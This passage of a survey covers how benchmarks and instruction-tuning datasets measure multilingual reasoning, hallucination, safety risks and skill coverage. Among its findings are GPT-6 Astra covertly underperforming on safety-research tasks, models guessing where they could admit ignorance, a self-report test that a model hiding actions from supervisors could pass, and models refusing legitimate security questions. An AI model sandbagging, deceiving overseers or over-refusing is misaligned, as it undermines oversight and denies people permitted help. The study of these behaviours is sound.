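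*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that popular multilingual tests put too much weight on reasoning and multiple-choice questions. It proposes having a model translate a text through a sequence of languages and back into the original language, then comparing the two versions. The results correlated at 0.94 with users' ratings of the models. However, researchers cannot tell from a damaged final text alone at which step the model went wrong.

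Behaviour can also vary by language. In *LSR* (2026), a small test with 14 prompts per language, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful requests much less often in four West African languages than in English.

### An experiment on reasoning in other languages

Training data has gaps too. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they learn this from mostly English examples. According to Mofakhami and colleagues, the second release of Nvidia's Nemotron training data translates the requests and answers into five languages but leaves the reasoning in English. Models trained on such data often reason in English whatever language the user writes in. Users who don't read English then can't check the steps, and the model may lose some of the request's meaning.

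Mofakhami and colleagues tested which training data would lead a model to reason in the user's language. They started with Tiny Aya, a small model that supports about 70 languages, and used supervised fine-tuning with three kinds of data:

- about 1.7 million English examples with written-out reasoning
- translated reasoning examples in ten other languages, with at most 5,000 per language
- ordinary requests with direct answers, including chat and translation, in 67 languages

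The ten languages were German, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Bengali, Arabic, Persian, Swahili and Zulu. The team then tested the models on languages for which it had held back all reasoning examples.

The first comparison varied the number of languages with reasoning examples. Ten models were each trained on examples in English and one other language, five on English and two other languages that share a region, and one on English and all ten other languages. For held-out languages, the table gives the share of answers in which the model reasoned in the language of the question.

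| Languages with reasoning examples, besides English | School maths | Commonsense | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| Two | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Ten | 60% | 42% | 16% |

Training on more languages raised scores on all three benchmarks, but going from one language to ten added 46 points in school maths and only 6 in following instructions. Accuracy barely changed, so the models were learning which language to reason in without getting better at solving the problems. More languages may also have meant more translated examples in total, in which case variety would not explain all of the gain.

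The second comparison tested the value of ordinary requests. Reasoning examples in the ten languages made up 10% of every mixture, and the team replaced some of the English reasoning with ordinary multilingual requests. These did include the held-out languages, but without any reasoning. On school maths in those languages, raising the share of ordinary requests from zero to 10% had a large effect:

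| Share of ordinary multilingual requests | Reasoned in the user's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 49% |
| 10% | 89% | 67% |

This time accuracy also rose, by 18 points. The best share of ordinary examples was about 20% to 30%. At around 40%, the models increasingly skipped the reasoning and answered immediately, as they had learned to do from those examples.

English reasoning data was still necessary for hard mathematics. In a further experiment with 44 other languages, adding more English data steadily improved maths scores, while scores for writing and following instructions hardly changed after the first 10%. Much of the maths improvement was on problems that weren't in English, which shows that the skill transferred between languages.

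The team's final model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, learned from reasoning examples in English and those 44 languages. It reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on each of the six benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, its accuracy in languages other than English was at most two or three points lower than that of a version trained on the same data but with all the reasoning in English. On the sixth, advanced maths, it scored 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for the English-reasoning version.

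These results come from one small model that had been trained on the held-out languages before fine-tuning, so they don't show what would happen with a language that was new to it. The high rates also depend on an added instruction to think in the prompt's language. And the team used software to identify the language of the reasoning, but didn't ask speakers whether the reasoning was fluent or sensible.

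### When a language appears only as chat or translation

Many instruction-tuning datasets include some languages only in chat or translation examples. The experiment suggests that these examples can help a model reason in those languages even if the dataset has no reasoning examples in them, so developers may not need to collect reasoning examples for every language they support.

But other training data also contributed to the transfer from chat and translation examples. Every mixture in the second comparison also contained reasoning in ten other languages and a large amount in English. When trained on English reasoning alone, the model used the user's language only 12.8% of the time and averaged 36.7% accuracy across five benchmarks. A developer whose dataset has English reasoning and multilingual chat, but no multilingual reasoning, can't assume the same transfer.

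Developers also can't assume that transfer between languages will extend to every task. The large gain in accuracy was in school maths, and the first comparison found much weaker transfer in following instructions. If a dataset has chat in 67 languages and reasoning in ten, developers should count the languages for each skill separately and test models trained on it for reasoning in some of the other 57.

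Even a language with reasoning examples can have very few in some categories. In the data for the final model, Malay has 1,430 examples in mathematics and 1,976 in science, but only 159 in the general category, where Arabic has 11,270. A list of supported languages would not show this difference.

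## Behaviour: refusals, admitting ignorance and safety risks

Most of the tests so far measure ability, such as whether a model can solve a maths problem. Behaviour tasks measure what a model tends to do when it could respond in more than one way. A model that can explain how to pick a lock may do so or decline, and a model with no information about a village may admit that or make up a population figure. Accuracy benchmarks can miss these tendencies entirely. On a multiple-choice exam with no "I don't know" option, a model that usually invents facts can get the same mark as one that usually admits ignorance.

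A tendency can also change while ability stays the same. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) that ranged in seven steps from encouraging caution to encouraging answers to questions beyond the models' knowledge. For eleven of the twelve, the measured tendency correlated with the instructed one at 0.89 or more. A behaviour score measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

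Ratings of tendencies slightly improve predictions of ordinary test results. Adding them to the 18 ADeLe scales raised the predictions' AUC (0.5 for guessing) by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training, and by close to zero on benchmarks included in training. Small gains are to be expected, since tests such as civil service exams mostly reward ability.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

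Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and lets the model decline to answer. The company defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate's denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second overall.

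Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, an accuracy of 60%, and never give partial answers. The first has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it answers 236 of the other 400 questions wrongly and declines 164. The second has a rate of 4%, so it answers 16 wrongly and declines 384. When the first model gives an answer, it is wrong 28% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the second.

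Scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as a declined question, as Artificial Analysis argued when it introduced the test in 2025. Its main measure is therefore the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The change of scoring rule affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies a lower accuracy of about 59%.

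A low rate isn't enough either, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question. The rate is useful only alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but wasn't among the top three on the net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

The Intelligence Index weights accuracy on these questions twice as heavily as avoiding hallucinations, according to a breakdown by machine-learning researcher Raschka, so GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing did little harm to its rank.

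The behaviour can change quickly between generations of models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate model on the test and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 2025 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable, but removing them is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 11% or less. Google may have worked on the problem because it showed up in a prominent test, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

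Hallucination rates from different sources often can't be compared directly. In 2025, OpenAI reported results for two models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Its o3 model was more accurate than the earlier o1 (59% against 47%) but hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 16%). OpenAI appears to have divided the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Artificial Analysis' formula would give hallucination rates of about 80% for o3 and 30% for o1 on the same results.

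Even a developer's own figure can change. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Neither number contradicts the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because that is a later model evaluated on a different test.

### A list of concepts from inside the model

Nobody could test for guessing until someone had thought of it as a problem. To look for neglected skills and behaviours, Bohacek and colleagues' method, Competency Gaps, takes the list of what to check from inside a language model, so nobody has to write one first.

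A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model uses each one for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert this list into a much longer one and then rebuild the original from it. Training also penalises it for using many entries at once, so nearly all the entries are zero for any one token. As a result, single entries often respond to one recognisable thing, such as football news or loops in computer code.

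Bohacek and colleagues call each autoencoder entry a concept. To label a concept, a language model reads passages that strongly activate that concept and writes a short description. The autoencoder they used for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 entries.

For each benchmark item, they average a concept's activation over the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. They then calculate two numbers for each concept:

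coverage = the concept's total activation over all items / the average total for all concepts

score = sum over items of (result × activation) / sum over items of activation

A coverage of 1 is average for the benchmark. The score is the model's accuracy, with most weight on the items where the concept is most active.

Suppose there are only two concepts, arithmetic and refusing requests, and a benchmark consists of three maths problems. The last problem is about a bottle of sleeping pills, which activates the refusal concept.

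| Problem | Result | Arithmetic | Refusing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples in a crate | right (1) | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Splitting a bar bill | right (1) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Doses in a bottle of sleeping pills | wrong (0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total activation | | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The average total is 1.0, so coverage is 1.6 for arithmetic and 0.4 for refusing. The model's score is (0.8 + 0.6) / 1.6 = 88% on arithmetic and 0.1 / 0.4 = 25% on refusing. To combine several benchmarks, the method averages coverage over all of them but averages the score only over those in which the concept is active.

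Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They found that 314 concepts, fewer than one in a hundred, were absent from all ten. These included explaining the assistant's limitations and why it needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay was among the ten least covered concepts, while discussion of English Premier League football was among the best covered.

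The lowest-scoring concepts similarly included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and keeping boundaries while offering help, along with cooking times and checking for palindromes. Concepts about commitment to helping the user scored among the highest.

### How far to trust the concepts

The finding about coverage is believable, since none of the ten benchmarks was designed to test polite refusals. The method also found gaps that people could confirm. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, it flagged the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis as poorly covered in MMLU, and a keyword search and manual review found no questions on either. It also ranked compilation and computer security among the least covered concepts in SWE-bench, whose twelve software projects include no compiler or security tool.

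Individual entries on the list of absent concepts are less reliable. For a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the list includes a concept labelled as mathematical reasoning and trigonometry, even though one of the ten benchmarks, MATH, has trigonometry questions. Either the label is wrong or another, nearly identical concept responded to those questions. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionaries contain poor and near-duplicate concepts.

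The scores are harder to interpret. In the invented example, the model scored 25% on refusing requests because it got a sum wrong, though nobody had asked it to refuse anything. In the real study, a low score on polite rejection likewise means that Llama did badly on questions that activated the concept, which doesn't show that it is bad at declining requests. It may even have refused questions it should have answered, which would be the opposite weakness. Bohacek and colleagues caution that a concept's activation doesn't measure competence in it.

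Low scores may also rest on very little text. The study labels a concept as a weakness only if its score is practically zero, and a concept active on a handful of questions can reach zero much more easily than one active on thousands. For three other models, the team showed only concepts active in at least five benchmarks and fifty items, but it reports no such filter for Llama. Because the concepts about boundaries are among the least covered, their scores are probably among the least certain. The scores were stable when the team repeated the analysis 100 times with a random fifth of the items removed, but that stability is an average over all concepts. The method also doesn't control for difficulty, so hard questions can look like a weak skill.

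Qwen3-4B had scored poorly on a concept for foreign languages and names, so the team ran a follow-up experiment, giving it a logic problem about two people ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without names and three times with them. If names had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The team didn't try names such as Tom and Mark, so any names might have caused the drop.

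The method can't find a concept that the model lacks. If a model had never learned to recognise commands hidden in a web page, for example, its dictionary might have no entry for them, and the method would then miss both the benchmark gap and the weakness. The five models in the study have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so a larger model's dictionary might well produce a different list.

Bohacek and colleagues also suggest that gaps in benchmarks may lead to weaknesses in models, but they didn't train any models to test this.

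### Comparing benchmarks with a European code of practice

A legal text can also supply the list of behaviours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how. The code lists capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and propensities, such as discriminatory bias. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which of the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each question tested.

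The shares below are averages over the six benchmarks, weighted equally so that MMLU, which supplies 59% of the questions, does not dominate. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
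| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |

Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and conflict with them. Autonomy had five questions.

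The large numbers at the top of the table are misleading. MMLU supplies more than 88,000 of the hallucination questions because the labelling counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with no option to admit ignorance, so its scores can't show whether a model lacks a fact or tends to invent facts. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the 738 questions from TruthfulQA a far better test. MMLU's test set also has only about 14,000 questions, so the total probably includes the much larger set of practice questions distributed with it.

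The 12.4% for harmful use comes entirely from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Gemini labelled 1,852 of them as harmful use and exactly the same number as hallucination. Prandi and colleagues conclude that harmful use is a high priority in the exam. A labelling error seems more likely, since the questions are academic. Likewise, most of the questions labelled as involving images or other media are plain text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram.

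The zero counts are more reliable. On 597 questions that experts had labelled, Gemini found 76% of the capability labels, so it would probably have found at least a few questions about evading oversight if there were many. But that sample would contain few or no examples of the rarest categories, so the check is little evidence of how well Gemini recognises them. The format of the benchmarks is a better reason to believe the zeros, because a written exam question can hardly test whether a model would copy itself to another computer.

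MMLU is meant to test academic knowledge, so its zeros are coverage gaps only if a developer offers it as evidence of safety. Prandi and colleagues chose the six benchmarks mainly because large developers often report them. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported results on it. Companies run private safety tests too. The study therefore shows that popular general benchmarks provide almost no evidence about the most serious risks, not that nobody tests for them.

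Private tests can also have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model. Most public safety tests are in a few languages, and almost none are in low-resource ones.

### When each item counts at its worst

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) draws on benchmarks that do test dangerous behaviour. Its Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, uses 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks to compare 18 models on the four main risks in the EU code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

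Models may have memorised published items, so the team scores only altered versions. Four alterations change the wording, formality or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Another version adds a simulated workplace with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish the task. Each response gets a score, where 100 is the safest possible. The average gives equal weight to the altered wordings and the workplace scenarios. The worst-case score is the average of the lowest scores for each item.

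| Model | Altered wordings | Workplace scenarios | Average | Worst case | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Across the 18 models, the worst-case score was about 15 to 37 points below the average. Some drop was inevitable, because the lowest of several numbers can't be higher than their average. Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of all versions and its failures are scattered at random. The chance that it responds safely to all five versions of an item is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its worst-case score is 31 points below its average. This would happen even if the benchmark covered every relevant behaviour, because the drop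 measures inconsistency rather than missing skills.

Scoring mistakes also have a larger effect under the worst-case rule. If graders wrongly failed 3% of a perfectly safe model's responses, its average would be 97%, but its worst-case score would be about 86%. Some altered items no longer test the original harm. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% preserved the harm. For manipulation, only half of the 16 sampled rewordings did. When one version in five tests something else, a low score on that version can decide the whole item's result.

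The average scores of Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than a point, but Llama's worst-case score is 13 points lower. The scoring rule alone can't explain this gap, because all the models faced the same items under the same rule. Llama's failures are spread over more items than Qwen's. This makes Llama the riskier of the two when an attacker can keep rewording a request, though the average is a better guide to a typical user's experience.

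The average also hides Qwen's weakness in workplace scenarios, where it scored 16 points lower than on altered wordings. Llama did about equally well on both. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found a drop that was visible only when tasks were split by purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

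The Systemic Risk Index also has coverage gaps. Its dashboard lists eleven tests for harmful manipulation but only one for loss of control, although each of the four risks makes up a quarter of a developer's overall score. The loss-of-control test asks models to choose between answers about, for example, whether they want power or would side with other AI systems against people. It measures what a model says about itself, so a model that gives reassuring answers but hides its actions from a supervisor could score well.

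A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe, so Emmerson and colleagues also test whether models answer legitimate questions about computer security. These results don't count towards the index. Both columns below use worst-case scores, so refusing even one version of a legitimate question lowers the result.

| Developer | Safety on cyberattack requests | Willingness to answer legitimate questions |
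|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.3 | 54.6 |
| xAI | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenAI | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Google | 52.3 | 76.3 |
| Meta | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 10.2 | 98.8 |

The safer a developer's models are on cyberattack requests, the more legitimate questions they usually refuse. But xAI's models were nearly as safe as Anthropic's on the harmful requests and scored 22 points higher on the legitimate ones. Someone who saw only the safety scores would miss that 22-point difference.

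## How the coverage of instruction-tuning datasets is measured and compared

Size is a poor guide to how well an instruction-tuning dataset will work. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of training one small model, Llama 3 8B, on different datasets. It uses AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges whether each answer is better than one from a version of GPT-4. Llama 3 8B won 9.1% of the comparisons after training on GenQA's 6.47 million examples, and 22.7% after training on 300,000 examples from Magpie.

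A large instruction-tuning dataset can repeat the same few skills. Researchers check for this with measures that range from word counts to skill labels.

### Counting words and measuring distances

The simplest measure counts the different verb-object pairs in a dataset's requests. "Write a poem", "write a letter" and "solve the equation" make three pairs. This count can be too high, because fifty requests for a poem that use fifty different verbs, such as "write", "compose", "draft" and "pen", make fifty pairs but require only one skill. It can also be too low, because "solve the puzzle" is one pair whether the puzzle is a crossword or a chess problem.

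Explore-Instruct, a 2023 method, uses a language model to divide a subject such as mathematics into smaller and smaller tasks and write examples for each. This is a sensible way to look for missing skills, but the paper bases its claim of broader coverage on counts of verb-noun pairs, which are a poor measure of skills.

Variety of wording and topic doesn't guarantee a better model either. UltraChat's developers tracked both across 1.5 million conversations, but Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, note that this did not significantly improve the models trained on it. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned real users' queries into about 18 million templates and used them to make over a billion pairs of requests and answers. They describe many older collections, made from academic language tasks, as narrow and unrealistic. Their own data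 is more varied, but the number of templates doesn't measure how many skills it covers.

A second kind of measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One such measure is the average distance between the embeddings of a dataset's requests, and a higher average means a more varied dataset. *emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a tool for such measures, tested them on samples of 1,000 lines of text. The average distance rose as the samples went from news alone to a mix of news, research abstracts and video transcripts. Part of the rise may have come from the order in which the sources were added, because each new source was more varied in itself than the one before.

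How far apart two prompts are in meaning can differ from how far apart they are in the skills they need. A question about eating a third of a pizza may be far from one about flooding a third of a field, though both need the same subtraction. Requests to summarise a contract and to find its loopholes may be close together but need different skills.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, found a large difference between two ways of judging similarity. They measured how far a dataset falls short of the greatest possible variety:

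shortfall = (1/N) × log(det R / det L)

The shortfall is (1/N) × log(det R / det L), where N is the number of examples, L is a table of the similarities between them, and R is the same table for an artificial dataset whose examples are scattered at random. The determinant, det, gets smaller as examples become more alike. For two examples with similarity s, it is 1 − s², so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19. If det R is 1, the shortfall is ½ × log(1/0.19), or about 0.83. At a similarity of 0.1, it is only about 0.005.

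Wang and colleagues found that a dataset's shortfall in variety didn't usefully predict how well a trained model followed instructions when they based similarity on text embeddings. When they used gradients instead, the shortfall had a correlation of −0.85 with AlpacaEval scores, so models trained on more varied datasets tended to score higher. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's parameters, so examples with similar gradients teach similar things. But gradients depend on the answers as well as the requests. In the same study, answers from a more capable model made a dataset look more varied, so the correlation may partly reflect better answers.

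### Tags from a language model

Tags describe requests more directly. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to tag the intentions behind each request in a range of public datasets, without giving it a list of tags to choose from. ChatGPT produced over 100,000 different tags. Lu and colleagues reduced these to about 6,600 by dropping tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merging those with the same meaning, such as "information request" and "request for information".

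They defined a dataset's coverage as the share of the full tag list that appears in it. If the list were algebra, translation, poetry and debugging, a dataset with only algebra and poetry would have 50% coverage. They also measured complexity, the average number of tags per request. Datasets of mathematics and programming problems had low coverage but fairly high complexity.

GPT-4 judged the tags correct for 96.1% of sampled requests, but it looked for wrong tags rather than missing ones. Dropping rare tags is a bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps. If only fifteen requests in the collection ask a model to admit ignorance, their tag is dropped from the list, and a dataset with no such requests can still reach 100% coverage. Du and colleagues later built a list of 21,378 tags from about seven million examples, dropping every tag that appeared fewer than 100 times. However, they included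 any request with a tag that appeared fewer than 200 times in the starting material for their new dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject.

Kaur and colleagues first took a list of skills from two existing datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples, released in 2023) and UltraChat. They then made a second list without existing datasets, by asking GPT-4 Turbo to name topics that users ask about and the skills each topic needs. For each list, GPT-4 Turbo wrote and answered requests that combined two randomly chosen skills. Mistral 7B trained on 4,000 of these examples won 29.8% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons with the first list and 36.7% with the second, corrected for answer length. This fits their suspicion that a list taken from older datasets inherits those datasets' limits, though the two lists may differ in other ways.

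Developers now also use skill lists to plan what data to write. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024) describes a training set with 285,966 examples generated from a taxonomy of skills, including poetry, email writing and logical reasoning. People wrote a few examples for each subcategory, and a language model produced the rest.

### CDT's three labels

In September 2025, Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CDT*, proposed a fixed taxonomy for comparing datasets. The name stands for cognition, domain and task, and a request gets labels of all three kinds:

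- Cognition describes the thinking involved. The 18 labels, which the team adapted from a theory of human intelligence, include quantitative reasoning, hypothesis generation and originality.
- Domain is the subject. There are 33, such as law, astronomy, food and coding.
- Task is what the user wants done. The 16 types include summarising, rewriting, classifying and brainstorming.

A request to identify the rhyme scheme of a poem, for instance, combines pattern recognition, literature and detection. Multiplying the numbers of labels gives 18 × 33 × 16 = 9,504 possible combinations. Mo and colleagues define two measures:

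coverage = combinations in the dataset / 9,504

balance = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the dataset's examples that have a given combination. Suppose a dataset has four examples, two that share one combination and two that each have their own. It covers three combinations, so its coverage is 0.03%. Its balance is −(½ log ½ + ¼ log ¼ + ¼ log ¼), or about 1.04. If all four examples had different combinations, the balance would be 1.39.

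Balance in this sense depends partly on coverage, because its maximum rises with the number of combinations. A dataset spread evenly over 100 combinations scores 4.61. A dataset that puts 30% of its examples into one combination and spreads the rest over 999 others scores 5.45, although it is much less even. Dividing the score by its maximum would fix this. *Tmax* (2026), which compares seven datasets for agents that type commands into a computer, uses a balance score with a maximum of 1. Its own data is spread over all nine of its domains, while the earlier datasets are heavily concentrated in one or two.

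Full coverage isn't a sensible target for CDT either. Few users will ever need a model to run a program about astronomy that tests word fluency, but that combination counts as much toward coverage as any other.

To label large datasets cheaply, Mo and colleagues trained three small models on labels from GPT-4o. On a test set, these matched GPT-4o's labels 93.1% of the time for cognition, 81.2% for domain and 80.9% for task. If the errors are independent, all three labels match GPT-4o's for about 61% of requests. A single mismatch puts a request in a different combination of cognition, domain and task.

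CDT also covers reasoning in much more detail than languages or behaviour. "Multilingualism" is one domain among 33, so the labels don't distinguish Swahili from French. The task type closest to behaviour is "bias and fairness", which concerns checking outputs for bias or harm. No label covers declining a request or admitting ignorance, so a dataset could have excellent coverage with no examples of either.

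### Eight datasets and their AlpacaEval scores

Mo and colleagues measured the coverage and balance of eight public datasets (Chain of Thought, Dolly, Open Assistant, Flan V2, WizardLM, Alpaca-GPT4, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions) and compared the results with the AlpacaEval scores of models trained on each one. Datasets with higher coverage and balance generally had higher scores. WizardLM and Alpaca-GPT4 did well on all three, while Chain of Thought and Flan V2 did poorly. Open Assistant had only moderate coverage but good balance and a strong score, which Mo and colleagues take as a sign that balance matters.

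With eight datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and Mo and colleagues show theirs in a chart without giving a coefficient. Open Assistant has moderate coverage and a good score, but one dataset can't show that balance helps, because it differs from the others in many ways. For example, volunteers around the world wrote Open Assistant, while employees of one company wrote Dolly.

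Alpaca-GPT4, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions are exceptions. They have similar coverage and balance, but their AlpacaEval scores differ widely. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the answers, which GPT-4 wrote for Alpaca-GPT4 and much weaker models wrote for the other two. CDT labels only the requests, so its measures of coverage and balance don't reflect the quality of the answers.

AlpacaEval is also a narrow test of what a model learns from a dataset. It consists of open-ended requests, and its judge tends to favor long answers. Wang and colleagues showed the effect of this preference by training models on different selections of 10,000 examples from Alpaca's 50,000. A model trained on a random selection won 18% of its comparisons, one trained on examples with varied gradients won 26%, and one trained on the examples with the longest answers won 39%. Chain of Thought and Flan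 V2 come largely from academic tasks, many of which need only a short answer, so their low scores may reflect answer length as much as coverage.

### Coverage and depth

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in a larger study, *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, by building their own datasets. They started with two million examples and set aside a random fifth for testing. To measure a dataset's coverage, they used embeddings to place every example on a flat map, divided the map into a grid of 500 × 500 squares, and counted the squares that the dataset's examples occupied.

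Depth is meant to capture how much a model can learn from one example. Wu and colleagues estimated how much training lowered a model's error on the answer, divided this by the answer's length, and multiplied it by the number of skills the example needs. They then ranked each example against its neighbours on the map, because some subjects have lower errors than others. From the pool they drew 36 datasets of 20,000 examples with different coverage and depth, trained a model on each, and fitted this equation:

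log(test error) = β₀ + β₁ × log(depth) + β₂ × log(coverage)

Both β₁ and β₂ were negative, so greater depth and coverage were associated with lower error. If β₂ were −0.1, for example, doubling the coverage would lower the error by about 7%. Depth and coverage together explained over 70% of the variation in test error.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of eight published datasets, since all 36 datasets are the same size and come from one pool. But the test examples come from that pool too, so a dataset confined to a few regions of the map should be expected to do worse, because it lacks examples like many of those in the test. The error also measures how well a model predicts the reference answers, not whether it answers correctly. The 70% figure is for coverage and depth combined.

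Du and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested the same idea with a better outcome measure. They removed training examples that resembled AlpacaEval's questions, trained Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 examples, and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Scores rose with both coverage and depth but appeared to depend more on coverage.

Coverage on a map explains much less about the differences between published datasets. Du and colleagues measured how evenly 20,000 examples from each dataset spread over the map, using the same entropy formula as CDT's balance. Magpie and Infinity Instruct Subject had nearly equal scores, 4.98 and 5.02, but Llama 3 8B won 22.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons after training on Magpie and 36.2% after training on Infinity Instruct Subject. Infinity Instruct Subject also has harder requests and nearly five times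 as many examples, and either difference could account for more of the gap in win rates than its slightly greater spread.

### When only coverage changes

To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers need datasets with the same number of examples and equally good answers, because data quality can also have a large effect. Kaur and colleagues took skills from 5,200 random Alpaca examples and had GPT-4 Turbo write 1,000 new examples that each used one of those skills. Mistral 7B won 27.0% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons after training on the new examples and 11.1% after training on the original 5,200. The skills were mostly the same, so better requests and answers probably made most of the difference.

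In an early attempt at a controlled test, Lu and colleagues drew sets of 6,000 examples from a pool of about 306,000. The sets had the same average number of tags but different tag coverage. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, generally rose with coverage but hardly changed between 50% and 90%. Lu and colleagues suggest that some tags, such as "software development" and "C++ programming", overlap so much that adding them contributes little. The answers in the examples came from four datasets, so their quality may also have varied with coverage.

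Mo and colleagues used CDT to choose a fifth of a pool of 270,000 examples, taking roughly equal numbers from each combination of labels. They compared Llama 2 7B trained on these examples with the same model trained on a random fifth of the pool, and with the model before this training.

| Benchmark | Before training | Random fifth | Fifth chosen with CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 43.5 | 45.0 | 46.1 |
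| Exam questions (MMLU) | 45.2 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 41.6 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 31.9 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Questions in several languages (TyDiQA) | 47.8 | 50.4 | 53.2 |
| Average | 42.0 | 42.7 | 44.3 |

The average rose by 2.3 points with CDT, but the score on hard reasoning (BBH) fell by 2.8 despite the broad coverage. With Mistral 7B, the BBH score rose instead, from 57.6 to 60.0. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because choosing evenly across combinations may also have changed how many examples came from each of the pool's four sources.

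Methods for selecting training examples often change both their quality and their variety. *H-MSAE* (2026) compares several ways of choosing 50,000 examples. Random selection kept a broad range of examples, while another method chose examples that were better on average but less varied. A difference between two models trained on such selections could come from either quality or variety.

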